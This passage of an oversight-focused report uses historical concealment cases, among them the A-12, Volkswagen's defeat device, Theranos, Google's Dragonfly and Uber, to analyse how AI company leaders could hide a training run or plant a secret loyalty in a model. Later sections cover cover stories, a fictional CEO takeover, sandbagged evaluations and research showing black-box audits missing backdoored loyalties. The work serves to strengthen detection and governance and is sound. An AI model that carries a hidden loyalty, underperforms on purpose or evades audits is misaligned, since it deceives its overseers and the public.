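The president or Congress had approved all four of these programmes, so their secrecy was aimed mainly at outsiders. The secrecy around the A-12, a stealth bomber for the Navy's aircraft carriers, also kept information from Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense.

In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12 aircraft under a contract with a ceiling of $4.8 billion. The companies would pay any costs above that. The A-12 was a special access program from the start. Every month the companies sent a cost report to the Navy's program manager, who forwarded the reports to the Secretary's office every quarter. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), that office stored them under special access rules.

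*The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba 2026) is by a former senior analyst in the Pentagon unit that checked such reports for large contracts. His unit could not see the A-12's reports, so for two years the evidence was in the Pentagon but unavailable to the people best able to interpret it.

The unit got access only because the Cold War was ending and Cheney had ordered a review of four major aircraft. The unit's head, Gary Christle, first saw the reports on 26 March 1990. Within a day or two he estimated that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion.

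Officials mentioned an overrun to Cheney on 28 March, as a few hundred million dollars, and again on 5 April, as $1 billion, but they didn't stress it either time. John Betti, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, thought Christle knowledgeable but regarded him as a "new kid on the block" on this aircraft. Christle, a specialist, was new because he had been kept out of the compartment until recently, and that made him easy to dismiss.

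On 26 April Cheney told Congress that the programme would continue, and raised no obstacle to finishing it under the existing contract. Eight days later the companies admitted to the Navy's programme manager that they would very likely exceed the ceiling. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991), the manager wanted to brief the Navy's top weapons buyer, but an admiral had him reduce his points to two pages. Someone then cut them to one page, and the officers eventually decided not to raise the matter. On 31 May the Navy ordered six more aircraft for $1.2 billion. The companies formally announced the delay and the overrun the next day.

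Cheney refused to rescue the contract, and the Navy cancelled it in January 1991. The Pentagon had spent about $3 billion on the programme, according to the GAO.

Secrecy reduced the number of people in a position to object, but ordinary optimism and self-interest caused much of the damage. The Inspector General found no evidence that anyone in the Secretary's office had deliberately suppressed Christle's estimate, and the Navy's own inquiry concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the problem if people had used them properly. The Pentagon comptroller's staff had access, and in October 1989 they had already projected a one-year delay and a $500 million overrun, but they withdrew the warning after Betti and the Secretary of the Navy disagreed with it. Abba adds that one admiral held back bad cost figures so that they would not distract a senior Navy official from approving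 the next stage.

The security rules also gave the contractor power over its inspectors. In January 1990 a team of Pentagon cost reviewers had to hand their notes to General Dynamics before leaving its plant. One set disappeared, and the company later decided that the missing notes had contained nothing classified. The Inspector General questioned any procedure that gives a contractor control over its overseers' work. The same objection applies to evaluators inside an AI company if the company can hold or edit their notes before the board has a copy.

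The companies' public accounts also contained a clue. The partners had agreed to share profits and losses equally, but for the quarter that ended in June 1990, General Dynamics reported a loss of $450 million on the A-12 and McDonnell Douglas reported none. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee noticed the mismatch, which was visible only by comparing the two companies' accounts, and asked the Inspector General to explain it.

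### What the programmes have in common

Each cover story explained something people could already see, such as a launch, a ship or a building site. AI companies could explain a busy cluster in the same way. The suppliers were real and did real work. If an auditor had asked Lockheed whether it was building aircraft, or Rockwell's subsidiary whether it had bought the land, either could have truthfully said yes. Wirecard's bank balances, by contrast, failed that kind of check. To uncover the secret programs, the auditor would have had to ask who the work was for and what it would do.

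Few people with access to these programs were responsible for questioning the spending. One senator complained that no inspector general had supervised the headquarters project, which left only the congressional committees to oversee it. Some people did read the A-12's cost reports, but for two years Christle was not one of them.

The secrets mostly came out through events that their keepers did not control. A rival's air defences exposed the U-2, and a burglary followed by competition among journalists exposed the *Glomar Explorer*. A staff member's drive to the airport led to the audit of the NRO's headquarters. A review that Cheney had specially ordered uncovered the A-12's overrun, but he learned how serious it was only after the companies announced it. None of these exposures began with a participant reporting wrongdoing, which is unsurprising because the participants generally had good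 reason to think their work was authorised.

A board can schedule reviews rather than wait for an accident. Cheney's review gave a specialist access to the A-12's original data, and the specialist found the overrun within two days. The review still failed because Betti relied on assurances from the Navy and the companies, and Cheney endorsed the programme. A board could regularly examine all of the company's largest computing projects without suspecting any one of them, but it would have to hear the specialists' findings directly.

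### The programmes nobody can count

These cases cannot show how often secrecy succeeds, because they are the ones that became public. Hagen raised the same objection to Grimes's leak formula. If five secret programmes became public against their keepers' wishes, the failure rate would be 50% if there were ten programmes in all, but 0.5% if there were a thousand. The GAO could not give an exact number of special access contracts even in the 1980s, when it had a mandate from Congress to look.

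The known cases are probably unusual in other ways. They were large, and several ran into trouble, which gave people a reason to investigate. A modest programme that met its budget would have attracted less interest. The surviving accounts also come largely from the agencies that ran the programmes, and those agencies chose what to release. The CIA, for example, blacked out the U-2's costs in one copy of its history and left them visible in another, released in 2013.

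CORONA is a partial exception, because the government chose to disclose it long after it had ended. If officials declassified every secret programme from a given year, researchers could count how many had leaked first. An AI company has no duty to disclose its old secrets, so a run that stayed hidden until its records expired would never be counted.

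## Volkswagen, Theranos and other companies that hid things from boards and staff

The secret government programmes had the approval of a president or Congress. Company managers have also hidden important facts from colleagues, directors and regulators, often without approval from above. Four cases between 2006 and 2018 are well documented. Three, at Volkswagen, Theranos and Uber, led to criminal convictions, so much of the evidence comes from courts. The fourth, Google's Dragonfly, is the most similar to a secret training project because it was a secret engineering project at a software company.

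### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides took full effect with the 2007 models. Its engineers could not design an engine that met the limits and still appealed to customers, so they wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test, in which a car runs on rollers and follows a published sequence of speeds. The software, which American law calls a defeat device, kept the emissions controls fully working during the test and weakened them on the road, where the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

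Volkswagen installed the software in about 585,000 cars sold in the United States. In September 2015 the company said that about 11 million diesel cars worldwide had it.

In January 2017, Volkswagen accepted as true the statement of facts in its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the Justice Department. According to the statement, the deception lasted from May 2006 to November 2015, and many people in the engine department knew about it, including several who disliked it.

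| Date | What engineers reported | What their supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | An email warned that a function borrowed from Audi was "pure" test-cheating and unusable in the American cars | Authorised its use |
| November 2006 | A briefing explained the software's purpose | Told them to continue and not to get caught |
| October 2007 | Team members argued over the project at a tense meeting | Let it proceed |
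| July 2012 | Engineers suspected that the software was causing exhaust parts to fail | Told them to destroy the document that explained it |
| April 2013 | Engineers asked whether to use the steering wheel's angle to recognise tests | Approved the change |
| April 2014 | A presentation covered new road tests and the possible fines | Decided to conceal the software from regulators |

The 2012 episode began as an ordinary repair problem. Some cars seemed to be staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. The resulting failures led engineers to the software, much as repair tickets could lead someone to an undeclared training run. But the two supervisors they told kept the secret, and the engineers then made the software better at recognising tests.

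The "supervisors" in the statement of facts were senior employees below the Management Board, which ran the company. One of them led engine development for all of Volkswagen and, in another role, supervised about 10,000 people. The statement does not say that anyone told the Management Board or the Supervisory Board that oversaw it.

How much the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, knew is disputed. American prosecutors charged him in 2018, alleging that he was informed of the cheating in May 2014 and again in July 2015 and let it continue. He denied wrongdoing. When he resigned in September 2015, days after the scandal broke, the Supervisory Board's executive committee said he had known nothing about the manipulation. In 2021, after a long investigation by outside lawyers, the board concluded that he had failed to look into the matter properly from late July 2015.

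### Why a road test worked when internal records had not

West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and they emitted up to about 40 times the laboratory limit. The results reached Volkswagen in about March 2014.

California's regulator then spent more than a year asking increasingly specific questions and running its own tests. Volkswagen's staff gave it false explanations, such as driving patterns, and offered repairs that didn't fix the real cause. The regulators put the most pressure on the company by threatening not to certify its 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told the regulator that some cars controlled emissions differently in the laboratory than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted using a defeat device two weeks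 later.

Volkswagen's internal records were far more explicit than the road tests, but the engineers took their objections to the managers responsible for getting the cars to market. The road testers didn't need the records, because they could obtain the cars and measure their emissions in conditions the software did not recognise.

Around the time of the admission, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, and some asked an outside engineering company to delete its copies. Investigators recovered many of the files. The company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in U.S. criminal and civil penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

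### Theranos and its two sets of numbers

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run blood tests on a few drops from a finger. She and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, told investors that its own machines could do the full range of laboratory tests. The SEC (2018) alleged that the machines performed only about 12 of the more than 200 tests Theranos offered. The company ran most of the others on other manufacturers' analysers, some of which it had modified, or sent them to outside laboratories.

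Holmes and Balwani hid this partly by separating groups of employees. Balwani told laboratory staff to use code names in the computer system for the other manufacturers' machines, so that colleagues elsewhere in the company would not know about the machines.

Theranos staged demonstrations for important visitors. The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Holmes* (2025) recounts that they gave blood in a room containing a Theranos machine, which then ran a program that tested nothing. Staff analysed some of the samples on commercial machines out of sight. The court upheld the convictions of Holmes and Balwani for defrauding investors.

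Financial information was similarly divided. The company's controller, So Han Spivey, managed its books but did not prepare the revenue forecasts that investors received, according to CFO. A firm that valued the company's shares for employee stock options got a third set of figures.

| Revenue | Forecast in a document for investors | Forecast used to value the shares | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $140 million | About $1 million | Little more than $100,000 |
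| 2015 | $990 million | $110 million | No more than about $2 million |

Courthouse News, citing internal documents shown at the trial, reported a lower figure for 2014, about $14,000. On either figure, the investors' forecast was more than a thousand times too high. Anyone who had seen two of these columns would have had reason to question them, but Spivey testified that she did not recognise the investors' document.

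An auditor would normally compare such figures with the books. According to a summary by Prison Professors, Spivey said the company went years without audited accounts, which she found unusual. A weakly sourced account on stupid.blog says the accounting firm KPMG had planned a combined audit of 2009 and 2010 but disagreed with the company. Investors could have insisted on an audit before putting in more than $700 million between late 2013 and 2015.

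Holmes admitted adding the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies to favourable reports about Theranos's technology, and investors took the reports for independent endorsements. Pfizer had found Theranos's answers to technical questions evasive and had done no meaningful business with it after 2008. As at Wirecard, a call to the right outsider, in this case Pfizer, could have exposed the falsehood.

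### An eminent board and two junior employees

Fortune (2015) listed twelve Theranos directors in October 2015. They included former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, a former secretary of defense, two former senators, an admiral, a Marine general and two former chief executives of large companies. Another director was a former epidemiologist, and one of the senators had been a surgeon. Holmes and Balwani held the remaining seats. Holmes controlled most of the votes, so the others could not easily have removed her.

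Several directors had run far larger organisations than Theranos, but few could have judged whether a blood analyser worked. Asked in a lawsuit about allegations that the company was using existing technology, Shultz testified that he had assumed Holmes's claims were true and that "it didn't occur to me" to probe (Bloomberg, 2017). An equally distinguished board without technical advisers could just as easily accept an executive's account of what a computing cluster was doing.

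Erika Cheung joined Theranos's laboratory in October 2013, straight from university, and stayed six months. She saw the company's analysers fail quality checks and knew that staff were using modified Siemens machines for other tests. Tyler Shultz, George Shultz's grandson, checked the accuracy of the company's tests. By his account in John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood*, he saw that colleagues had left inconvenient results out of the accuracy figures. When he and Cheung compared what they had seen, they could tell that the company's analysers were unreliable both in trials and on patients.

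Tyler Shultz wrote to Holmes in April 2014, received a contemptuous reply from Balwani and resigned. He and Cheung also went to his grandfather, who believed Holmes. They then became sources for Carreyrou, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. Cheung wrote to the federal laboratory regulator in September 2015, and the *Journal* published its first article on Theranos the next month. The regulator's inspectors found failures that put patients in "immediate jeopardy".

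Two people in their early twenties worked out what the directors had missed, because their jobs gave them access to the raw test results. They knew little about the finances, but the results were enough. One director received the test data from his own grandson and still trusted the chief executive. An internal reporting channel would have to reach someone more willing to check.

### Dragonfly, a secret project at Google

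Google closed its censored Chinese search engine in 2010. In 2016 a few executives, including CEO Sundar Pichai, began discussing a new one, code-named Dragonfly. Engineers started work on a prototype in early 2017. It would block thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights", and link people's searches to their phone numbers.

The fullest account is The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). It relies on four people who worked on Dragonfly, of whom only the engineer Yonatan Zunger gave his name. Google declined to answer questions for the article.

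Google briefed only a few hundred of its 88,000 workers on the censorship plan. Leaders often discussed it aloud and took no notes at high-level meetings, which left fewer documents that could leak. Managers told some staff they could lose their jobs for mentioning the project to colleagues outside it. Teams within the project had to communicate through the staff of Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, even on technical matters. Zunger, who had worked at Google for 14 years, considered this highly unusual even for confidential work.

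Google required its legal, privacy and security teams to review every new product before launch. Zunger, one of only six to eight privacy and security reviewers, was responsible for Dragonfly's privacy review. The reviewers planned to ask, among other things, whether hackers could break into the system and whether users would control their own data. Zunger said Beaumont replied that he didn't know if he wanted them asking those questions.

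The reviewers wrote a report of more than a dozen pages warning that Google would become part of the Chinese state's surveillance system. Zunger expected to present it to Pichai and other leaders, but the meeting was repeatedly rescheduled. When it took place in June 2017, nobody told Zunger or the security team. He left Google for another job soon afterwards.

Caesar Sengupta, a Google executive, denied that anyone had sidelined the reviewers and praised Beaumont's integrity. Gallagher (2018), in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*, points out that Sengupta did not mention his own leading role in the project. Three other sources supported Zunger's account of Beaumont, which makes it more credible than Sengupta's denial, though they may have shared Zunger's dislike of the project.

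Some of the secrecy was directed at people above the project. Beaumont told staff that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google and a director of its parent company, had talked to Chinese officials about returning to the market. But staff were not allowed to discuss this with Brin, Pichai, the other co-founder or the head of the legal department, so they could not check whether Brin supported Dragonfly. In August 2018 Brin told employees that he had known nothing about it until the press exposed it. Two people on the project thought Beaumont might have misrepresented Brin's views to reassure them.

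If Brin's statement is true, managers hid a project involving hundreds of people from a director who also owned a large share of the company and had strong views on Chinese censorship. But Pichai, who was also a director, supported Dragonfly. The case is therefore better evidence that managers can keep one director uninformed than that a chief executive can deceive the whole board.

### How Dragonfly came out and what ended it

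Most of Google's staff learned about Dragonfly from the press in August 2018, more than 18 months after engineers started work. One source said Beaumont ideally wanted most people to hear of the project on the day it launched. About 1,400 employees signed a protest letter, and at least one senior researcher resigned.

The people who spoke to reporters knew that the chief executive backed Dragonfly. They objected to its purpose, and some felt that managers had dismissed their concerns. Staff who think a project is wrong may therefore talk about it even if top leaders have approved it. The team on a secret training run might have less to object to, since training stronger models is their normal work.

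Once staff knew Dragonfly existed, they could look for it in Google's records. An engineer counted at least 215 people assigned to it, full-time or part-time, in an internal memo. In March 2019 employees told reporters that they had found hundreds of recent changes to Dragonfly-related code and about 100 people still assigned to the project's cost centre. Google replied that work had stopped and the staff had moved to other projects. These were ordinary records, but before the leak few people would have known which names to look up.

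Dragonfly provides a rough check on Grimes's leak formula. If 300 people knew about the project for 18 months and the chance of exposure by then was 50 per cent, as Grimes assumed for his own cases, each person's chance of exposing it would be about 0.2 per cent a year, eight times the highest of his three estimates. At that rate, fifty people would have about a 3 per cent chance of exposing a 100-day run before it finished, and an 18 per cent chance of exposing it within two years. One controversial project that leaked can't support a forecast, but it suggests that a short run by a small team would be fairly safe from exposure even if the leak rate were much higher than Grimes estimated.

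A dispute over data finally stalled the work. Dragonfly's engineers had developed their system using searches from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned. The Intercept (2018) reported that managers had kept this from the privacy team. When the privacy staff found out, they confronted the managers, and the engineers lost access to the data. Firstpost (2018) wrote that the internal rift had effectively shut the project down.

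By then, American senators and the vice-president had also condemned the project, human rights groups had campaigned against it, and the trade war with China had delayed the official approval it needed. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project. The privacy team, which had failed to stop it while it was secret, succeeded after the public and their colleagues were watching.

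Dragonfly's exposure did not immediately produce full answers. In September 2018 Keith Enright, Google's chief privacy officer, told senators that the project existed but said he was "not clear on the contours" of it, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google's Official Story on China*. Either he was avoiding the question or he still did not know what the project included.

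### Uber's $100,000 reward for hackers

In October 2016 hackers found login keys in Uber's private code and used them to download customers' and drivers' records from its cloud storage. The data covered 57 million users and included about 600,000 driver's licence numbers, according to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over a similar but smaller breach.

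The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Sullivan* (2025) describes how Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, and a group of staff hid the new breach. The company paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which paid outside researchers for reporting security weaknesses. In return, the hackers had to delete the data and sign an agreement that described the theft as research. Prosecutors said the programme normally paid no more than $10,000, so anyone who reviewed its payments could have noticed this one.

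Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell the general counsel, but he told other employees that he had. This gave staff a reason not to raise the matter themselves, though they could have learned the truth by asking the general counsel.

The commission was also relying on Sullivan. He had testified to it about Uber's data security, and after the breach he approved new statements that the stored data was encrypted, although some of it was not.

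Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in the autumn of 2017. Sullivan told him about the incident but left out the size of the payment and falsely said the hackers had taken no data. At about that time, outside lawyers investigating the security team for Uber's board uncovered what had happened. Khosrowshahi fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach in November, about a year after it happened. A jury later convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony.

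Khosrowshahi had no part in the original decision and a strong reason to learn about old problems before he became responsible for them. Leaders who hide a training run must consider what their successors will find in the records. A routine review by outside lawyers whenever a company changes its chief executive or head of research would make use of new leaders' incentive to find old problems.

### The four cases compared

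Nobody has published a budget for Dragonfly. If each of the 215 people in the engineer's memo cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads and worked on nothing else, the staff would have cost about $65 million a year, or 0.3 per cent of the parent company's 2018 research and development spending.

| | Volkswagen | Theranos | Dragonfly | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew | Dozens of people at least | Two executives in full, laboratory staff in part | A few hundred people | The security chief, the chief executive and some staff |
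| Cost of the hidden activity | Probably small, for a software function | Not known | Perhaps $65 million a year | $100,000 |
| Others who saw a trace | Engineers investigating broken parts | The controller, Pfizer | Privacy and security reviewers | Anyone who reviewed bounty payments |
| Time to exposure | Nearly 9 years from the decision to proceed | 2 years from the launch in shops | 18 months | 1 year |
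| Who exposed it | Outside testers and regulators | Junior employees, a reporter and a regulator | Staff who spoke to the press | A new chief executive and outside lawyers |

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost $190 million, more than any of these secrets did, and finance staff exposed none of them. The cases are therefore weak evidence about whether a budget analyst would notice that much spending. Despite its cost, the run would need far fewer people than Dragonfly did, because most of the money would go to chips.

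At all four companies, someone saw evidence of what was being hidden and understood it well before the public did. The secrets lasted because those people obeyed, left or reported to someone who already knew. The engineers at Volkswagen and the reviewers at Google even took their objections to senior managers. A board would gain more from giving such people a way to reach it than from collecting more records that the same managers control.

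The shortest concealment lasted about a year, more than three times as long as a 100-day run. Like the sample of government programmes, this one is biased because it includes only cases that became public.

### Whether the secret had to meet the outside world

Volkswagen's secret was in diesel cars it sold, so anyone with the right equipment could find the emissions discrepancy without help from an employee. A car sold in 2012 could still be tested in 2014. Theranos sent its results to patients, some of whom got different results from a second test elsewhere. The hackers who breached Uber knew the secret from the beginning, and federal prosecutors later charged them.

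An AI company can use an unreleased model without selling it to customers or getting a regulator's approval, at least under the rules in force in late 2026. If Volkswagen had never sold its cars, road testers would have had no emissions to measure, and exposure would have depended on engineers who stayed silent for almost nine years.

Dragonfly shows that a secret project can leak before it launches. But managers had told its staff to be ready to launch by early 2019, so they had a deadline for objecting, and much of their objection concerned the people who would use the product. A team training a model that executives meant to keep for themselves would have no obvious victim to point to and no launch date to act before.

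Once the model's owners began to use it, colleagues might still notice that an executive's private team was producing software or research faster than the known models allowed. That would be a much weaker clue than a car's exhaust, because colleagues would have no measurement to compare it with and there could be many innocent explanations.

A secret loyalty in a model that the company sells is closer to the Volkswagen case, because customers and researchers could examine the model's behaviour for as long as they had access to it. The official emissions tests missed Volkswagen's cheating because its engineers knew the tests in advance, so outside testers would need to examine a model under conditions that its developers had not anticipated.

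## Cover stories that hide a project's purpose

Google's managers tried to keep most of the company from learning that Dragonfly existed. The leaders of an AI company may have an easier option, because their staff expect large training runs. They could let colleagues see the run, give it an innocuous description, and hide only the model's purpose. Scheduler logs, invoices and power readings would all be accurate, but colleagues couldn't use them to find out whom the model was meant to serve.

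The argument that this would work has four premises:

1. A frontier company trains so many models that one more attracts no suspicion.
2. Leaders have acceptable reasons to restrict who knows about a model.
3. People who hear such a reason stop asking.
4. A model's purpose leaves no trace that an overseer could check.

One more training run attracts no suspicion unless it is so large that other teams lose chips to it and want to know which model is using them. Leaders could name a model as a cover story, but staff would then expect to see it.

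People often stop asking questions once they have an acceptable reason. Truman did for a while, and so did the congressmen who toured the uranium plants, but none of them worked on the project. Someone who prepares a model's training data or tests its answers can learn a good deal about its purpose without asking anyone.

The last premise is the weakest. A project's purpose rarely shows in financial records or power readings, but it affects what data the model is trained on, what the tests look for and who may use the model. An overseer with access can check all three.

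### Respectable reasons for secrecy

The premise about acceptable reasons is the strongest. A competitor that steals a model's weights gets the benefit of a very expensive training run for almost nothing, and can learn a lot just by training on the model's outputs. OpenAI tightened its security after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025 that was allegedly trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which draws on a *Financial Times* report, lists stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff.

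The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes "information tenting", which limits employees to the projects they have clearance for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry, only cleared staff could discuss it in shared offices, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. "You either had everything or nothing," one insider told the *Financial Times*. OpenAI has since refined the rules. It released o1 as a commercial product in 2024.

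Government contracts are another reason. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a 2026 summary of a longer research paper, notes that frontier models already serve military personnel on classified networks and support military targeting.

Restricted access is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one large project in a thousand is improper, and that every improper project restricts access but so do 40 per cent of proper ones. A restricted project then has about a 1 in 400 chance of being improper, up from 1 in 1,000. Who is excluded matters much more. If every improper project excludes the audit committee's own technical adviser, but only 1 per cent of proper ones do, a project that excludes the adviser has about a 1 in 11 chance of being improper. Fear of theft can justify keeping the weights from that adviser, but it hardly justifies withholding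 the project's name, size and purpose.

Security against theft also does little to prevent tampering. Banerjee and Aarne note that the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights from theft, but that nobody has produced an equivalent for preventing unauthorised changes to a model. A company that tightly controls who can copy a model could therefore still have poor controls on who can alter it.

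### Four possible covers

The simplest cover story is that the run is training the company's next model. This would explain the chips, the cost and the secrecy, but staff would expect the model to reach customers or at least appear in their internal tools, and product teams would plan around it. Companies keep some models unreleased, as Anthropic did with Model 2, so the lack of a release would not prove the story false. Even so, a director could ask who is using the model.

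Safety research would be a harder cover story to challenge if the hidden purpose were a secret loyalty, because researchers openly train disloyal models to practise catching them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built and released 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a secret loyalty. An engineer who found a dataset that taught a model to favour some person could reasonably assume it was for a similar experiment. But these experiments are small. The AuditBench models started from existing ones with 14 or 70 billion parameters and needed only a little extra training, so this cover story would not explain a run on 29,000 chips. A model altered for research should also stay isolated, so the cover story would fail if an auditor found that a model the company uses or sells was derived from it.

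Leaders could cite a security restriction to explain why records are closed, but they would still need a cover story about the run's purpose for anyone senior enough to ask.

Claiming that the project is classified government work could silence the most people, including some directors. American rules for contractors generally require the chair of the board to hold a clearance, and let the board formally exclude other directors from classified information. The exclusion leaves a record, and at least one director may still ask questions, although at Anthropic the chair is also the company's president. The covers that American agencies used for their own secret programmes worked partly because the agencies were the customers. With an invented contract, a cleared director could ask the supposed customer directly whether it had ordered the work, much as EY could have asked Wirecard's bank about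 the money. Finance staff would also expect the agency to pay.

### What a cover has to match

Whichever explanation leaders chose, it would have to agree with facts that different people hold.

| Fact | Who could notice a mismatch | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length of the run | Compute planners, researchers who lost chips | A "small safety study" that occupies 29,000 chips for 100 days |
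| Data | Data reviewers, storage engineers | A large dataset with no known origin, or one unrelated to the stated aim |
| People assigned | Research managers, product and safety teams | A "next product" that no product manager or safety tester has heard of |
| Results shown later | Evaluation staff, outside evaluators, directors | No model, no paper, or a model far weaker than its computing should have produced |

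No single row is conclusive, since research plans change and expensive runs fail. The comparison is useful because an explanation that satisfies one observer can contradict what another knows. A compute planner may accept that a run is for safety research, while the head of safety research would know that no such study exists. Someone has to compare what the two know, and the most direct way is for the audit committee to collect the stated purpose of every large run in writing and show the list to the heads of the teams it names.

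Results are the hardest part of a cover story to fake over time. Researchers can roughly predict a model's performance from the computing used to train it, so a disappointing result from a very large run raises questions. Forethought warns that leaders could instruct a secretly loyal model to underperform deliberately in evaluations. A board that doubted a reported failure could have its own evaluators test the saved checkpoints, including by training the model further to see whether its scores jump.

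### Keeping specialists convinced for months

Truman had one telephone call with Stimson, whereas a training team works on its model every day and is good at noticing when results don't fit an explanation. For a large run aimed at a capability that only a few executives would have, the cover story would need to satisfy these specialists for the whole 100 days and afterwards, when they would expect to publish, ship or at least use what they had built. The leaders would also have to keep explaining the lost chips to everyone else.

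As AI agents replace specialists, leaders may need to convince fewer people of a cover story. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

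Senior staff still approve costly pre-training runs, according to Pistillo and colleagues. This is more reassuring about an AI system acting on its own than about executives hiding a run, because the executives a board would need to check are among those who give approval.

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* imagines a chief executive who says he is investigating insider threats after the discovery of foreign spies. A few compliant employees give him the access he lacks, and AI agents then do the technical work. Secrecy and fear of spies have left the company's teams barely talking to each other, so nobody compares what they know. The story is fiction and shows only that the idea is coherent. More usefully, it recommends giving the chief executive no more access than the job requires and having several people approve sensitive permissions.

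### A loyalty added with very little training

The chief executive in the story alters models that the company is training openly, so he doesn't need a secret frontier run. This is the smallest case of a hidden purpose, and most records would not show it.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the term "principal" for the person or group that a secretly loyal model serves, such as an AI company executive. The loyalty may be narrow, where the model gives a fixed response to a specific signal, or broad, where it looks for opportunities to serve the principal in every conversation and chooses its own methods.

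One real case resembles a model being loyal to its company's owner. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from information the model had about who made it. Nobody has shown otherwise, but the case shows that a company can release a model that defers to the company's owner without announcing that it does so.

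Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first deliberate examples of models with a narrow secret loyalty. They trained three versions of Qwen 2.5, an openly available model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, on about 60,000 artificial conversations. The altered models encouraged users who already held extreme views to take harmful action in favour of one politician, but behaved like ordinary assistants with everyone else. In new test conversations with such users, the loyalty appeared about 70 per cent of the time at all three sizes, compared with at most 1 per cent in conversations about a different politician.

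The amount of computing is tiny. Assuming the conversations averaged 1,000 tokens, the same training on a model with a trillion active parameters would take about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. That is roughly 340 chip-hours, or $930 at the rental price used earlier. The smallest run in the earlier tables is 200 times larger. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done the job in under a second. It would be too small to stand out in a budget, reach an audit threshold or show up on a power meter, and it would be one entry among thousands in a scheduler's log.

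Training a broad loyalty might take much more compute. Lamerton and Roger also trained a model to give one fixed reply to one fixed phrase, which took fewer than 1,000 examples. The more complicated behaviour needed about sixty times as many. A researcher in *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* expects a loyalty that guides a model's goals to need substantially more data than a simple trigger does. Even with a hundredfold increase, the training would still take less than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

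### How well auditors find a hidden loyalty

If the computing records don't help, an auditor has to examine the model or its training data. Lamerton and Roger tried both approaches. Their model tests were "black-box": the auditor could exchange text with the model but not look inside it. Some tests used fixed prompts, such as direct questions or the opening words of a confession for the model to complete. Others used Petri, an AI agent that holds longer conversations with the model.

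| What the auditor knew | Fixed prompts that exposed the loyalty | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| That the model might have a hidden aim or loyalty | 0% | Could not tell altered models from unaltered ones |
| What sets the loyalty off | 0% | Could not tell them apart |
| Who benefits | 0 to 17% | Largely could not tell them apart |
| Both | Not a real audit, since the prompts gave the answer away | Loyal behaviour in 40 to 50% of conversations |

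Even the bottom row is less encouraging than it looks, because the smallest unaltered model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations. The samples were small, with 30 answers for each fixed method and 20 Petri conversations for each combination of model and level of knowledge.

Reading the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the loyalty conversations into ordinary ones and had an AI monitor rate 100 random examples from each mixture. When attack data made up 12.5 per cent of the mixture, 5 of the 7 examples with the worst rating were part of the attack. At about 3 per cent, 1 of 3 was. One correct flag is enough to start an investigation. Anthropic used to do this kind of check by sampling its post-training data, and these results are a reason to resume it. But the position paper warns that training data can pass on a trait even when each example looks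 harmless, so this check can also fail.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested other auditing tools by giving an AI investigator ten guesses at each model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time through ordinary conversation and 58 per cent with the best additional tool. Tools that examine a model's internal activity did worse than the best black-box tools, despite having fuller access to the model. The behaviour was easier to detect when the researchers had trained the model on documents describing it than on demonstrations of it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise finds that training methods strongly affect what interpretability tools can detect, so a tool that succeeds in an experiment may not detect a loyalty that someone trained differently.

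*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, which tests for a suspected behaviour by training a model on examples that openly show it, adjusting only a small fraction of the model's trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour learns it more readily than one that doesn't. The method distinguished five altered models from their unaltered counterparts when ten kinds of prompting could not, and then did the same for seven AuditBench models. None of the twelve had a secret loyalty, and the researchers have not tried the method in a realistic audit.

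### Narrowing the search

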